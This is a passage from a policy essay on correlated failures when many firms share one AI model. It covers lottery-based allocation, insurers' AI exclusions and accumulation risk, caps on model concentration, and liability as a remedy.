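Using a lottery lowers the success rate only slightly because predictions near the cut-off are not very informative. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people to select those most likely to stay out of work for at least a year, who would then get help. About 44% of the whole group did so, compared with 63% of the quarter whom the models picked. Allocating half the places by lottery lowered the success rate by only 0.8%.

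Another version of the lottery uses chance where the data about a person are unclear. The researchers trained 11 models on different halves of the data. Anyone all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the others had a chance that depended on how many models had picked them. With one common type of model, this left 32% of the places to chance and reduced the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%.

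Employers have to hold separate draws for borderline applicants. Someone with a one-in-four chance at each of ten employers has a 94% chance of at least one interview, but if a vendor held a single draw and sent the result to all ten, the chance would be one in four. The total number of interviews doesn't change, so when a borderline applicant gains an interview, someone else loses one.

Lotteries also do little for people for whom a model's predictions are badly wrong because its training data included nobody like them. Jain and colleagues tried a separate draw for such outliers in the Swiss data, but it had so few places that each person's chance was only about 1% to 4%. They rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the evidence, not by comparison with other defendants.

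### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the risk that many clients suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from an AI failure. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, $19 million will cover all the claims in at least 199 years out of 200. If all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the average stays the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion to meet the same standard, about fifty times as much.

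Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, usually spread their risks around the world, because a hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. But a faulty AI model can affect clients in both places on the same day.

In 2025 and 2026 many insurers prepared to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest one removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion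 that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. Berkley's exclusion is more relevant to the lending example, because a wrongly refused loan is a financial loss that general liability policies would not normally cover.

In July 2026, it was still unclear how many insurers would use these exclusions. Regulators had approved more than 41% of the filings and rejected under 1%, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. By contrast, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI errors with the backing of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The law firm Fenwick compares these developments to cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded the risk from ordinary policies and then sold separate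 policies for it.

The exclusions are consistent with a fear of accumulating losses but don't prove that insurers have it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that AI creates exposures nobody had contemplated and that, without the exclusions, underwriters might refuse to cover a client at all. A rise in lawsuits is another likely reason for the exclusions.

An insurance exclusion also doesn't reduce the risk of a shared failure, and it leaves firms to pay for the losses themselves. Insurers could do more good by continuing to sell cover and asking every client which model it uses. They could then charge the 61st lender on model A more than the first lender on model C, which would make concentration more expensive without any action by a regulator.

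### Worse models, wrong guesses and existing law

The most obvious objection to limits on concentration is that they push firms towards worse models. In the hiring simulations, the newest models served employers best even though their errors were more correlated. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how fast damage grows. Suppose 100 lenders share a model with a 1% yearly chance of failure, and a limit of 25% per model would spread them evenly over four:

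| Assumption | Highest failure rate at which four models still do no more damage than one |
|---|---|
| Damage grows with the square of failures, and the models fail independently | 3.6% |
| The same, but the models' failures have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Damage grows in proportion to failures | 1% |

A limit makes sense only where simultaneous failures are much worse than scattered ones and the alternative models fail at different times. Few regulators could show today that either condition holds. Staged release and tested substitutes are easier to defend, because firms can keep using the best model in the meantime.

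Regulators may also set the numbers wrongly, as with the bank surcharge. In 2015 the Federal Reserve adopted a second formula for American banks with fixed coefficients, so a bank's score rises as the economy grows even if the bank becomes no more important. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues make this complaint on behalf of the largest banks' lobby in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, but the Federal Reserve accepted part of it in March 2026 and proposed to adjust the coefficients for growth every year. Together with other changes, this would lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the changes were still not final on 1 December, so the correction has taken more than ten years.

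Banks also lobby for the formulas that benefit them. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) describes how JPMorgan and Bank of America criticised a change to the measure of short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. Fixed numbers in AI rules would probably go out of date faster than those in bank rules, which is a reason to prefer rules that need few of them. A joint exercise, for example, can reveal that a backup is too small even if nobody predicted it.

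Others would rely on general law. Competition authorities can block a merger between two model developers, but a developer that wins 60% of lenders as customers by offering a better product has normally broken no law. Liability looks more promising, because a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But most of these lawsuits concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. A borrower refused by every bank may never learn that the banks shared a model, and may not have lost enough to sue.

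Liability is also weakest for the largest losses, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. If a developer has $2 billion and a fault could cost its customers' clients $10 billion, the $8 billion it could not pay gives it no financial reason to take more care. Insurance could fill some of that gap, but only if insurers are willing to cover many claims from one fault.
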